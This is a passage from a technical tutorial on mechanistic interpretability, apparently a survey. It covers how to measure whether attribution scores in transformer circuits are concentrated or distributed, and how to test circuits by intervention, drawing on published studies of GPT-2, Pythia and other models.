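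Signed shares give another result. The net score is 5, so the first head accounts for 100% of it, the second for −80%, the third for 20%, the fourth for 0% and the MLP for 60%.

The net score of 2 estimates how much the later node would lose without the attention block. The block's absolute total of 10 is more informative for locating the computation that affects the output, because a net score of 2 could also come from one weak head and three that contribute nothing. Reporting both totals shows that the heads' scores partly cancel.

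### Measures of concentration

Most measures start by turning absolute scores into shares that sum to 1. With $n$ units and scores $s_i$, the share of unit $i$ is $p_i = |s_i| / \sum_j |s_j|$.

- The top-$k$ share is the sum of the $k$ largest shares.
- The effective number of units is $1 / \sum_i p_i^2$, which is the formula used above in a different form.
- Entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. It is 0 if one unit has everything and $\ln n$ if all units have equal shares. Researchers often divide it by $\ln n$ to get a number between 0 and 1. Others convert it into a second kind of effective number, $e^H$.
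- The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, compares the shares with an equal division. If $p_{(1)}$ is the smallest share and $p_{(n)}$ the largest, then

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{(i)}\, \frac{n - i + \frac{1}{2}}{n}.$$

It is 0 if all shares are equal and $1 - 1/n$ if one unit has everything.

For the five scores above, these measures give:

| Measure | Two sublayers | Four heads and an MLP | Finer graph looks |
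|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 share | 60% | 38% | more distributed |
| Effective number | 1.9 | 3.3 | more distributed |
| Effective number as a share of all units | 96% | 66% | more concentrated |
| Entropy | 0.67 | 1.27 | more distributed |
| Entropy divided by $\ln n$ | 0.97 | 0.79 | more concentrated |
| Gini coefficient | 0.10 | 0.40 | more concentrated |

The measures disagree because some count units and others compare that count with the number available. The difference shows when we change the graph by splitting every unit into $m$ equal parts or by adding units that do nothing.

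| Measure | Every unit split into $m$ equal parts | Units with zero score added |
|---|---|---|
| Top-$k$ share, with $k$ fixed | falls | stays the same |
| Effective number | multiplies by $m$ | stays the same |
| Effective number as a share of all units | stays the same | falls |
| Entropy | rises by $\ln m$ | stays the same |
| Entropy divided by $\ln n$ | rises unless already 1 | falls |
| Gini coefficient | stays the same | rises |

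Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested 15 measures against six criteria, most of them from the study of wealth inequality. Two of the criteria match the columns of this table. Duplicating every unit should leave a measure unchanged, and adding units with a score of zero should make it indicate more concentration. Only the Gini coefficient met all six criteria.

The second criterion makes sense for wealth, since adding people with no money makes a population more unequal. It is less helpful for comparing granularities, because a finer graph usually contains many more edges that carry none of the signal. In GPT-2 small's head-level graph of 32,491 edges, the Gini coefficient is 0.9997 if ten edges share the whole signal equally and still 0.988 if 400 do. The effective numbers, 10 and 400, distinguish these cases much more clearly.

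Dividing entropy by its maximum does not make it comparable across granularities either. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) uses this division to make its measure of distributed computation independent of the number of neurons. The division fixes the maximum at 1, but intermediate values still depend on the number of units. If 24 sublayers have a normalised entropy of 0.50 and each sublayer's share is split evenly among 12 parts, the value rises to 0.72.

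In real graphs, edges split into different numbers of parts, which affects even the measures that pass the first test. Suppose one attention-to-attention edge and one MLP-to-MLP edge have equal scores. At head level, the first becomes 432 edges and the second stays one. If the 432 edges share the score equally, the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.50 and the effective number goes from 2 of 2 to 4.0 of 433, even though nothing about the model has become more concentrated. To avoid this, one can compare the heads within a block with each other before comparing them with MLPs.

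### Many small scores

Thousands of edges with near-zero scores can affect these measures more than the strongest edge does. The table below uses hypothetical scores for GPT-2 small, with 100 edges at 1 and the other 32,391 at either 0 or 0.001.

| Measure | Other edges score 0 | Other edges score 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-100 share | 100% | 76% |
| Effective number | 100 | 175 |
| $e^H$ | 100 | 718 |
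| Entropy divided by $\ln n$ | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.997 | 0.752 |

Of the two counts, the effective number changes less because it squares the shares, which makes small ones almost disappear. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) applies the same formula to the variation in text embeddings, calling it the "participation ratio", and notes that entropy is more sensitive to a long tail of small values. Entropy is useful if that tail is real, but the effective number is safer if it consists of gradient errors.

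Many researchers avoid the problem by keeping only the highest-scoring edges. In this example, keeping the top 400 edges reduces $e^H$ from 718 to 102. But the cut removes the tail of low-scoring edges whether it is real or spurious, so measuring concentration only among the top edges cannot show that the rest of the network carries little of the signal.

The way researchers turn scores into shares also affects the measured concentration. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* squares the contributions instead of taking absolute values, which gives more weight to large ones. For the five scores above, this lowers normalised entropy from 0.79 to 0.68. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) applies a softmax to a feature's scores for different tokens before computing entropy. This would be a poor choice for edges because the softmax treats a score of −4 as less important than a score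 of 0, and its result depends on the scale of the metric. It would give the +5 head 86% of the total, but only 21% if all five scores were a hundred times smaller.

Normalising for the size of the units can also change how concentrated the effects appear. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides activations into subspaces and patches each one. In one example, the Gini coefficient of the effects was 0.46. It fell to 0.22 when the researchers divided each effect by the number of dimensions in its subspace, and rose to 0.52 when they divided by variance instead. They regard values below 0.3 as showing no significant concentration, so whether the same patches show concentration depends on the normalisation.

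A large unit may score high only because it is large, so *Beyond Patching* adjusts for the number of weights. An MLP in GPT-2 small has about 24 times as many weights as a head, so dividing each unit's score by its number of weights would raise attention's share in the five-unit example from 77% to 99%. The corrected number measures effect per weight, not where most of the effect is.

None of these measures depends on which units have the high scores. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) makes this point about images, where scores on the object and scores on a few noisy pixels can look equally concentrated. Likewise, two edge graphs can have the same effective number when the signal runs through early MLPs in one and late heads in the other.

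### The smallest sufficient circuit

Researchers can also count how many units a circuit needs to reach a chosen faithfulness, such as 85%. This count depends on the circuit's behavior rather than the sum of all scores, so near-zero edges do not affect it directly. It also depends on the threshold and on how the researcher chooses the units.

Cancellation can have the odd effect of making a finer graph more concentrated by this measure, even in the absolute number of units needed. If the effects in the five-unit example are additive, the full effect is 5. At sublayer level, the MLP alone reaches 60% of that, so the circuit needs both units to reach 85%. At head level, the +5 head alone reaches 100%, so the circuit needs only one unit.

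Adding more units may then lower faithfulness. If we add them in order of absolute score, the second head lowers the effect to 20%, the MLP raises it to 80%, and the third head brings it back to 100%. A search that reports only the first circuit to pass the threshold would stop at the first head and miss the second, which strongly counteracts it.

Coarse units also set a lower limit on the size of a circuit. *MIB* (2025), which introduced the benchmark discussed above, scores nodes at the level of neurons because a single whole component would exceed the smallest size limits, leaving several circuits empty. To compare circuits across granularities, one should convert them into the same units. Ten edges between attention blocks in GPT-2 small contain 4,320 head-level edges, so a circuit with 500 head-level edges is much smaller, although it has 50 times as many edges.

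### Edges in series

As in the small network, a signal that passes through several edges in a row adds to the total score at each one. Suppose a signal of size 10 splits between two routes, with 6 going through a chain of five edges and 4 through a single direct edge. The scores sum to $5 \times 6 + 4 = 34$. The chain carries 60% of the signal but accounts for 88% of the total score, and the effective number of edges is 5.9 even though there are only two routes.

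Finer graphs can make this worse. If a graph treats each layer as one node, a signal that goes from an attention block to the MLP in the same layer does not cross an edge. Splitting the layer into two sublayers adds an edge between them, which increases the total.

Methods that look for the highest-scoring routes can have a similar problem. *MINAR* (2026), which adapts EAP to graph neural networks, builds circuits from complete routes between input and output, using a longest-path algorithm to find the highest-scoring ones. Complete routes prevent the dead ends that can make EAP circuits disappear during pruning. But the algorithm adds up the scores along each route, so a route with five edges can beat a direct edge that carries just as much.

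We can avoid double counting by choosing one depth in the network and adding up only the edges that cross it. In the two-route example, the direct edge and one edge of the chain cross each depth. Their scores are 4 and 6, which gives the correct shares and an effective number of 1.9.

For gradient scores, the signed sum at a given depth has a simple interpretation. Let $h$ be the residual stream at that depth. The outputs of all earlier nodes add up to $h$, and the gradients of all later inputs add up to the gradient at $h$, so

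$$\sum_{u \text{ before},\; v \text{ after}} \text{score}(u,v) = (h^{*} - h^{\text{cl}})^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial h}.$$

This is the gradient estimate for corrupting the whole stream at that depth. The small network has three places to cut:

| Depth | Edges that cross it | EAP total | Integrated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between $x$ and A | $x$ → A, $x$ → B, $x$ → output | −21 | −12 |
| Between A and B | $x$ → B, A → B, $x$ → output, A → output | −21 | −12 |
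| Between B and the output | $x$ → output, A → output, B → output | −12 | −12 |

Corrupting all the edges at any one of these depths gives the later nodes exactly what they receive in the corrupted run, so the true change is −12 each time. Integrated gradients give −12 at every depth, while EAP overestimates the change wherever the signal still has to pass through B. The same comparison is a useful check on real models, although there EAP-IG totals will match the gap between the clean and corrupted runs only approximately. If the scores at some depth sum to three times that gap, there is little reason to trust their shares at that depth.

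At head level, 17,617 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges cross the midpoint between layers 5 and 6. Many of them also cross other depths, and the edge from the embedding to the output crosses every depth, so adding the totals from different depths would count some edges more than once. Plotting the effective number at each depth is better than reporting a single number for the whole graph, because a signal may pass through a few edges in the early layers and many in the late ones.

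A depth cut removes double counting, but positive and negative attributions can still cancel. The five edges in the earlier example all cross the same depth, yet their signed total is 5 and their absolute total is 13.

### Averaging over prompts

Researchers normally average scores over many prompts before measuring concentration. This can make a signal look distributed even if it takes a narrow route on each prompt.

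Suppose 100 prompts all use one shared edge with a score of 1. Each prompt also uses one of ten specific edges with a score of 3, and each specific edge is used by ten prompts. On any one prompt, only two edges have nonzero scores, the specific edge has 75% of the total, and the effective number of edges is 1.6. When the scores are averaged over all 100 prompts, the shared edge scores 1 and each specific edge scores 0.3. The shared edge now ranks first, and the effective number is 8.4.

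Averaging can also have the opposite effect. If each specific edge helps on five of its prompts and hurts on the other five, its scores average to zero and only the shared edge remains.

| How the effective number is computed | Specific edges always help | Specific edges help and hurt equally often |
|---|---|---|
| For each prompt, then averaged | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| From averages of signed scores | 8.4 | 1.0 |
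| From averages of absolute scores | 8.4 | 8.4 |

Practice varies. Kramár and colleagues average absolute estimates, while *MINAR* averages signed scores and takes absolute values afterwards. To see how much the choice matters, Kramár and colleagues compute a cancellation ratio for each node $n$ over the prompt pairs $x$:

$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_x I(n;x)\right|}{\sum_x \left|I(n;x)\right|}.$$

It is 0 if the node's effect always has the same sign and 1 if positive and negative effects cancel completely. They report that effects often cancel across the Mary-and-John prompts, although they did not measure how many important nodes this would hide. They also found a few nodes that mattered only for a particular name. Averaging makes such a node look unimportant even if its effect never changes sign.

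The same formula works for units on a single prompt. In the five-unit example, it gives $1 - 5/13$, or 62%, for all five scores and $1 - 2/10$, or 80%, for the attention block.

Computing concentration separately for each prompt leaves in errors that would average out over many prompts, such as those from cancelling direct and indirect effects. Both the average of the single-prompt values and the value for the averaged scores are therefore worth reporting. If the first is 2 and the second is 50, the model probably uses different narrow routes for different prompts. If both are 50, the signal is distributed on each prompt as well.

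### A concentration claim from fine-tuned models

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, used EAP to study four fine-tuned models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They averaged signed scores over inputs, took absolute values, kept the top 400 edges and added their scores by layer. The normalised entropy of these totals across layers was consistently lower than that of the changes fine-tuning made to attention patterns, and they concluded that the components behind each task are concentrated in specific layers.

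The 400 edges clearly matter, since keeping only their components preserved at least 90% of task performance, and corrupting them did much more damage than corrupting 400 random edges. The evidence that they are concentrated in a few layers is weaker, because keeping only the top 400 edges can create that concentration. Suppose all 12 layers of GPT-2 small had the same total score, but three had a few strong edges and the other nine had many weak ones. If only the strong edges made the top 400, normalised entropy would fall from 1 to 0.44. Li and colleagues applied no such cut to the changes in attention patterns, which they averaged over all the heads in each layer. Comparing the two entropies is therefore biased towards finding that EAP scores are more concentrated.

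The same cut also covers different shares of the edges in different models. In head-level graphs with separate query, key and value inputs, 400 edges are 1.2% of the total in GPT-2 small but 0.025% in Llama-2-7B, which has about 1.59 million edges. Repeating the analysis with 4,000 edges and with no cut would show how much of the pattern depends on the cut.

### Baselines and what to report

An effective number of 3.3 means little without knowing what to expect from scores that have no structure. For $n$ independent scores drawn from a normal distribution around zero, the expected effective number is

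$$1 + \frac{2(n-1)}{\pi}.$$

This gives an effective number of 1.6 for two units and 3.5 for five, compared with 1.9 and 3.3 in the example. Both example values are close to what pure noise would produce. For large $n$, noise gives an effective number of about 64% of all units and a Gini coefficient of about 0.41, so a Gini coefficient of 0.4 is not evidence of concentration.

A second baseline shows what the finer units add. It is the same measure, computed after dividing each block's absolute total evenly among its parts. In the example, each head would get 2.5 and the MLP would keep 3, for an effective number of 5.0. The actual value is 3.3 because the heads contribute unequally, which the sublayer scores could not show.

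Neither baseline accounts for the structure of the network, such as the large number of edges between attention heads. A stricter test is to score the same graph using prompt pairs that differ in something unrelated to the behaviour. If these pairs give a similar effective number, the concentration probably comes from the graph or the scoring method rather than from the learned signal.

Repeating the measurement at several granularities also helps. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) did this for image models by merging neighbouring pixels, then recomputing entropy and the Gini coefficient. The values changed more for models trained to resist adversarial images than for the standard model, a difference that a single scale would not have shown. The equivalent for a transformer is to compare whole blocks, heads and single edges, using the same gradients throughout.

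A claim that a signal is concentrated or distributed should come with the following information:

| Item | What to state | Five-unit example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Nodes or edges, how finely they divide the model, and whether inputs and token positions are separate | Edges from four heads and one MLP to one later node |
| Total units | The number before any cut, and the number crossing each depth | 5, all crossing the same depth |
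| Sign treatment | Whether absolute values come before or after adding over positions, prompts and parts of a block, with both totals | Absolute values for each head; signed total 5, absolute total 13 |
| Measure | The formula, any threshold, and both the count and its share of all units | Effective number 3.3, or 66% of units |
| Null comparison | The same measure for scores without the structure in question | 3.5 for noise and 5.0 for an even division within each block |

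## Testing by intervention whether a signal is concentrated

A researcher who thinks that 400 edges carry a signal has to intervene on all 400 at once, because even accurate scores for single edges don't show what the edges do together. Keeping those edges and replacing everything else tests whether they are sufficient for the behaviour, and doing the reverse tests whether they are necessary.

### Keeping the circuit, then removing it

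In the sufficiency test, the model runs on the clean prompt, but every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value. Edges inside it carry whatever their source node outputs in this run, as in Edge Pruning with all mask values fixed at 0 or 1. Hanna and colleagues measure faithfulness as

$$\frac{m - b'}{b - b'},$$

where $b$ and $b'$ are the full model's metric on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $m$ is the metric with only the circuit kept. A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the corrupted run, and 1 means that it preserves the full effect. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

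The necessity test gives the circuit's edges corrupted values and leaves all other edges, called the complement, intact. If the complement has low faithfulness, the circuit is necessary for the behaviour.

The two results need not add up to 1. In the small network above, keeping only the route $x$ → A → B → output preserved a third of the effect. Corrupting those three edges and keeping the others leaves a metric of 1 out of 12, or 8%. Almost all of the effect therefore needs this route, but the route alone is far from sufficient. B squares its input, so A's contribution counts for more when $x$ also reaches B directly.

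Both tests start from the clean prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists two more that start from the corrupted prompt. Restoring the circuit's clean values should bring the behaviour back, while restoring the complement's clean values should not. Restoring the circuit is a weaker test of sufficiency than corrupting the complement, because the restored signal can continue through edges outside the circuit.

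### Comparison with random sets

A faithfulness of 0.85 is hard to judge without knowing how other edge sets of the same size score. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits for the copying task with 100 random sets containing the same number of edges, and every circuit scored higher than all 100. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six. However, the circuits for their smallest model contained about 31% of its edges. Removing that many edges could destroy almost any behaviour, so this test of necessity needs random controls too.

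Their random sets are also a weak control, because they drew the edges uniformly and did not require them to connect. If we draw 400 edges this way in GPT-2 small, on average only two lead into the output, so most sets contain few complete routes or none. A stronger control would assemble complete routes that match the circuit's number of edges and mix of edge types, at similar depths. Otherwise a circuit might outperform the random sets only because it contains more MLP edges, which may matter for almost any behaviour.

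Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, let the researcher choose which random circuits to compare with, and so how hard the test is. They also propose three stricter tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outperform each other equally often.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
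- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random route added for comparison.

Two circuits that researchers had hard-coded into models passed all three tests. Of four circuits found in trained transformers, the one for induction passed independence and minimality, and the one for Docstring passed only minimality. The circuits for the Mary-and-John and Greater-Than tasks passed none. A pass is fairly weak evidence, because the default assumption in each test is that the circuit is ideal, and a poor circuit can pass if there are too few examples to reject that assumption.

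### Reading a curve of faithfulness against size

Researchers can also add edges in order of score and measure faithfulness at each size. These invented curves show the main shapes:

| Share of edges kept | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few edges suffice | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Many edges each add a little | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Edges work only in combination | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
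| Opposing edges come last | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.00 |

The last curve would get an excellent circuit performance ratio, which is the area under the curve. *MIB* also defines the circuit–model distance, which counts values above 1 as errors:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|\,1 - f(C_k)\,\big|\; dk.$$

Here $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a fraction $k$ of the edges. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using the performance ratio to find components that make the model perform well, and the distance to explain everything the model does on a task. The distance is therefore the better choice for locating a signal, although it also gives most of its weight to large circuits.

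A curve gives only an upper limit on how many edges the behaviour needs, since a better ranking might need fewer. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, ACDC circuits had an accuracy of 88%. EAP-IG circuits of the same size reached 2%, and they needed five times as many edges to reach 60%. The EAP-IG curve alone would have made the signal look much more spread out. A steep early rise is good evidence that a small sufficient set exists, but a slow rise may only mean that the ranking is poor.

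### Replacement values

Researchers usually replace the values on edges outside a circuit with zeros, an average over many prompts, or the values from a corrupted prompt, which are often called counterfactual or resampled values. Zeros remove everything an edge carries, while corrupted values remove only what differs between the original and corrupted prompts.

Miller and colleagues show how the choice of replacement value affects which edges seem necessary, using a tiny transformer compiled from a program instead of trained. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". The model uses one of its edges only for token positions, which are the same in every prompt. Replacing that edge's value with one from a corrupted prompt preserves this information, so the edge looks unnecessary, but replacing it with zeros destroys the information and makes the edge essential.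 Three circuit-finding methods had seemed to miss part of the known circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues adapted two of them to score edges and defined the correct circuit using corrupted values, as the methods did.

The replacement value therefore partly determines what counts as the signal. On the Mary-and-John task, a circuit tested with zeros has to include whatever makes the model predict a name at all, while one tested with averages only has to include whatever determines which of the two names the model predicts.

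This choice can also change how concentrated the signal looks. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on this task in GPT-2 small with both kinds of replacement at the same threshold. The circuits averaged 353 edges with corrupted values and 2,195 with zeros, although their accuracies were similar (91% and 88%).

In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) argue for setting edges to zero rather than to corrupted values, which may leak the answer. On the Mary-and-John task, the clean and corrupted vectors on an edge had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. When the researchers set everything outside an ACDC circuit to zero, the circuit's accuracy was 51.6%, about chance. But the similarity alone does not show a leak, because the two prompts share almost everything except the relevant name, as a good corrupted prompt should.

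The usual objection to zeros is that they put the model into states it never normally enters, so removing even unimportant parts can break it. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that zeros reduced accuracy to near chance in models with at least 410 million parameters, whereas circuits tested with averages kept 14–68% accuracy across the five models. If the signal is a difference between two runs, values from the second run are the natural replacement. Zeros are more useful for testing whether a circuit can work on its own.

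### Nodes, edges and averages

Wang and colleagues tested their Mary-and-John circuit by replacing nodes with averages at particular token positions, and it recovered 87% of the logit difference. When Miller and colleagues replaced edges instead, the median recovery was well over 100%. Using corrupted values instead of averages lowered recovery, although the difference was statistically clear only for nodes. Replacing components at every token position also lowered it.

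Bayat Makou and colleagues found the opposite for nodes and edges. Accuracy rose when they also kept the source nodes' other outgoing edges. The results probably differ because the extra edges can either help or oppose the behaviour, and in both cases a claim about edges has to be tested on edges.

The order of averaging also affects the measured recovery. Suppose the full model's logit differences on three prompts are 4, 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3, 3 and 0.6. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 81%. Dividing prompt by prompt and then averaging gives 250%, because recovery on the third prompt is 600%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method also gave much higher values for the Mary-and-John circuit. Recovery on individual prompts reached tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. The ratio of averages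 is safer, but reports should also give the spread across prompts.

The baseline also affects the ratio. Wang and colleagues divide the circuit's logit difference by the full model's without subtracting the corrupted run's. In the earlier activation patching example, where the clean, corrupted and patched runs gave $+5$, $-3$ and $-1$, their formula gives −20%, while the formula from Hanna and colleagues gives the same 25% as before. The two formulas agree only when the corrupted run's logit difference is zero.

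Researchers still do not use a common procedure. For example, *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* notes that its results are hard to compare with those of DiscoGP, Yu and colleagues' method, because DiscoGP uses zero ablation.

### When two routes each suffice

If two routes can each produce a behaviour, removing either one alone has little effect on it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe such cases with logic gates. An OR gate needs at least one of its inputs, an AND gate needs all of them, and an ADDER gate sums them.

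To see what different scores detect, let the inputs $a_1$ and $a_2$ be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The table shows how the output changes when we intervene on one input, and the size of that input's gradient score.

| The later node computes | Corrupt one input in the clean run | Restore one input in the corrupted run | EAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADDER: $(a_1 + a_2)/2$ | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
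| OR: $a_1 + a_2 - a_1 a_2$ | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AND: $a_1 a_2$ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

EAP misses both inputs to the OR gate. Integrated gradients find them but give the same score in all three cases, so the score alone cannot show whether an input is replaceable or indispensable.

Learned masks and greedy searches such as ACDC make a redundant signal look more concentrated than it is. Chen, Yang and colleagues point out that these methods keep only some of the inputs to an OR gate, because one input is enough for full faithfulness and a second makes the circuit larger.

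They solve this by running the search twice, once by corrupting edges in the clean run and once by restoring them in the corrupted run. Edges that only the first search finds belong to AND gates, edges that only the second finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates. The two searches have to be equally strict, or some ADDER edges will end up in the wrong group.

Removing a circuit and testing the rest of the model can also reveal a second route. Yu and colleagues report that models still perform adequately without the circuits found by earlier methods, but their results support this only weakly. On a grammatical agreement task, accuracy was 54.6% after removing ACDC's circuit and 21–26% after removing DiscoGP's. On the Mary-and-John task, it was about 51% without ACDC's circuit and 49–58% without DiscoGP's. Guessing gives 50% on both tasks, because one offers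 two names and the other offers a correct and an incorrect form, so the model did not do much better than guessing on either task without ACDC's circuit.

An accuracy of 21% on such a choice means that the remaining model usually selects the wrong form. It must still contain information about the right answer, because reversing its choices would give 79% accuracy. The independence test from Shi and colleagues can detect this information, whereas low accuracy alone might suggest that the signal is gone.

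### Self-repair

Sometimes a second route becomes active only after an intervention. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer can increase the effect of another, which partly compensates for the loss. Wang and colleagues had already found that the Mary-and-John task has backup heads that take over when the main heads are removed.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary training text, and in other model families. It compared each head's direct effect on the output with the total change from replacing the head. If a head directly adds 2 to a logit but replacing it lowers the logit by only 0.5, later components must have made up the other 1.5. Many heads in later layers showed this self-repair, though it was imperfect.

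Self-repair can make a concentrated signal look redundant. We can distinguish self-repair from redundancy by comparing the other components' outputs before and after the intervention. The signal was redundant if a second route already carried it in the clean run, whereas a route that starts carrying it only after the intervention indicates self-repair. We can also prevent later components from compensating by holding them at their clean values while removing the first route.

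### Four patterns

Together, the sufficiency and necessity tests distinguish four ways in which a small set of units may contribute:

| Pattern | Keep only this set | Replace only this set | What to test next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Behaviour remains | Behaviour disappears | Random sets of the same size and type |
| Redundant | Behaviour remains | Behaviour remains | Replace the suspected second route as well |
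| Distributed | Behaviour mostly disappears | Behaviour mostly remains | Add units and see whether faithfulness rises steadily |
| Jointly acting | Behaviour disappears | Behaviour disappears | Look for the missing partners |

Intervening on an irrelevant set gives almost the same results as intervening on a small part of a distributed signal, so a set must do better than matched random sets to count as part of the signal.

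The pattern also depends on which units the researcher includes in the set. Adding the second route to a redundant set makes the set necessary, and adding the missing partners to a jointly acting set makes the set sufficient. If the enlarged set is still small, the signal is concentrated in it.

### Different circuits can pass the same tests

Passing both tests does not make a circuit unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions. The networks were small enough to check every possible circuit, and they found that many different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour.

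Chen, Jin and colleagues extended this objection to GPT-2 small by penalising each new search for reusing edges from earlier circuits. On the Mary-and-John task, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared only 96 edges. Each was 100% accurate with everything else set to zero, and removing either one from the model lowered accuracy to about 46%. Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that, unlike backup heads, both circuits are already active when the model runs normally.

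The removal results make this doubtful. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 edges of the second in place, yet the model can no longer do the task. The second circuit's success in isolation must therefore depend on the shared edges, on switching off the rest of the model, or on both. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal made the model fail, so the two circuits are not simply two inputs to an OR gate.

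The small overlap is also weaker evidence against a common mechanism than it seems. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, and the circuits share twice as many despite the penalty. Across 20 searches, 11 edges appeared in every circuit, which would practically never happen by chance. Those 11 edges alone reached over 90% accuracy.

But even this core is not essential. Three of its edges form a chain from the embedding through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, and reach 86.7% accuracy on their own. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is odd, because breaking one link in a chain should do as much damage as breaking two. When Chen, Jin and colleagues separated the prompts by the order of the names, they also found accurate circuits that avoided all three edges.

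Bayat Makou and colleagues saw similar variation without penalising overlap. They searched for circuits separately on prompts made of rarer words and prompts made of more common ones, repeating each search three times with new prompts. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits for the same range of word frequencies shared on average only 39% of their combined edges, but worked about equally well on each other's test data. In all but the smallest model, edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed 99% of the gap between the edges common to all conditions and the full circuits. They recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select.

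Some differences between circuits, however, reflect real differences in mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for different variants of one task can have low faithfulness on each other's prompts. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts therefore helps to show whether the mechanisms differ or the search just returned different results.

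Despite this objection, we can still claim that some set of 1,200 edges is sufficient, but we can't make the stronger claim that the signal sits only in these particular 1,200 edges unless repeated searches keep finding them.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Another objection is that localization does not help people change a model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared the success of edits to stored facts with the results of causal tracing, a form of activation patching that restores clean activations in a run corrupted with noise. How well an edit worked at a layer was essentially unrelated to whether tracing had located the fact there. The editing methods ROME and MEMIT changed facts through early-to-middle MLP layers even when tracing located the facts elsewhere. The result held for other localization methods, editing methods, models and datasets, so the use of noise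 in causal tracing is unlikely to explain it.

One reply is that tracing shows where restoring an existing signal brings back the behaviour, whereas an edit creates a new signal that only has to reach the output and override the old one. In the two-layer network, an edit to $f_0$ could succeed even if the original fact came from $f_1$. According to the paper, causal tracing is still a reasonable way to locate information.

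The editing results therefore undermine the assumption that the highest-scoring layer is the best one to change, though they do not refute a claim about where activations carry a signal. Someone choosing where to attach LoRA adapters should train them at several layers and compare the resulting behaviour.

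## What studies at more than one granularity have found

A circuit can pass the tests of sufficiency and necessity and still reveal little about a task, because the model may need the same units for everything it does. Li and Subramani, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, checked for this problem at two granularities in each of five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating Boolean expressions, the Mary-and-John task, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the easy half and the hard half of the ARC test. The coarse units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, 234 to 1,188 per model, and the fine units were single MLP neurons, 229,376 to 350,208 per model.

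They scored the units with EAP-IG and, separately, with RelP. Although the E in EAP-IG stands for "edge", they scored only nodes with both methods and summed each node's scores over token positions. The results therefore cannot show whether two tasks use the same MLP block through different edges or at different token positions.

### Consistency and specificity

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani kept the top 10% of units as that prompt's circuit. They defined the task's circuit as every unit that appears in at least half of the prompt circuits. They also tried other cut-offs for both steps.

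A circuit is consistent if prompts of the same task mostly use the same units. If $C_i$ is the circuit for prompt $i$ and $S$ is the task's circuit, they measure consistency as

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

A circuit is specific if removing it hurts its own task more than removing another task's circuit does. Let $\Delta_{A,B}$ be the accuracy that task $A$ loses, in percentage points, when the circuit of task $B$ is set to zero. With six tasks, the specificity gap for $A$ is

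$$\Delta_{A,A} - \frac{1}{5} \sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_{A,B}.$$

If addition loses 80 points without its own circuit and an average of 50 points without each of the others, its gap is 30.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Mean specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Mean specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

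The coarse circuits are consistent but hardly specific. Consistency is much lower in the neuron circuits, which are specific. A reuse of 3.9% is still far above chance. If each prompt selected 10% of the neurons at random, practically no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 prompts, so reuse would be practically zero.

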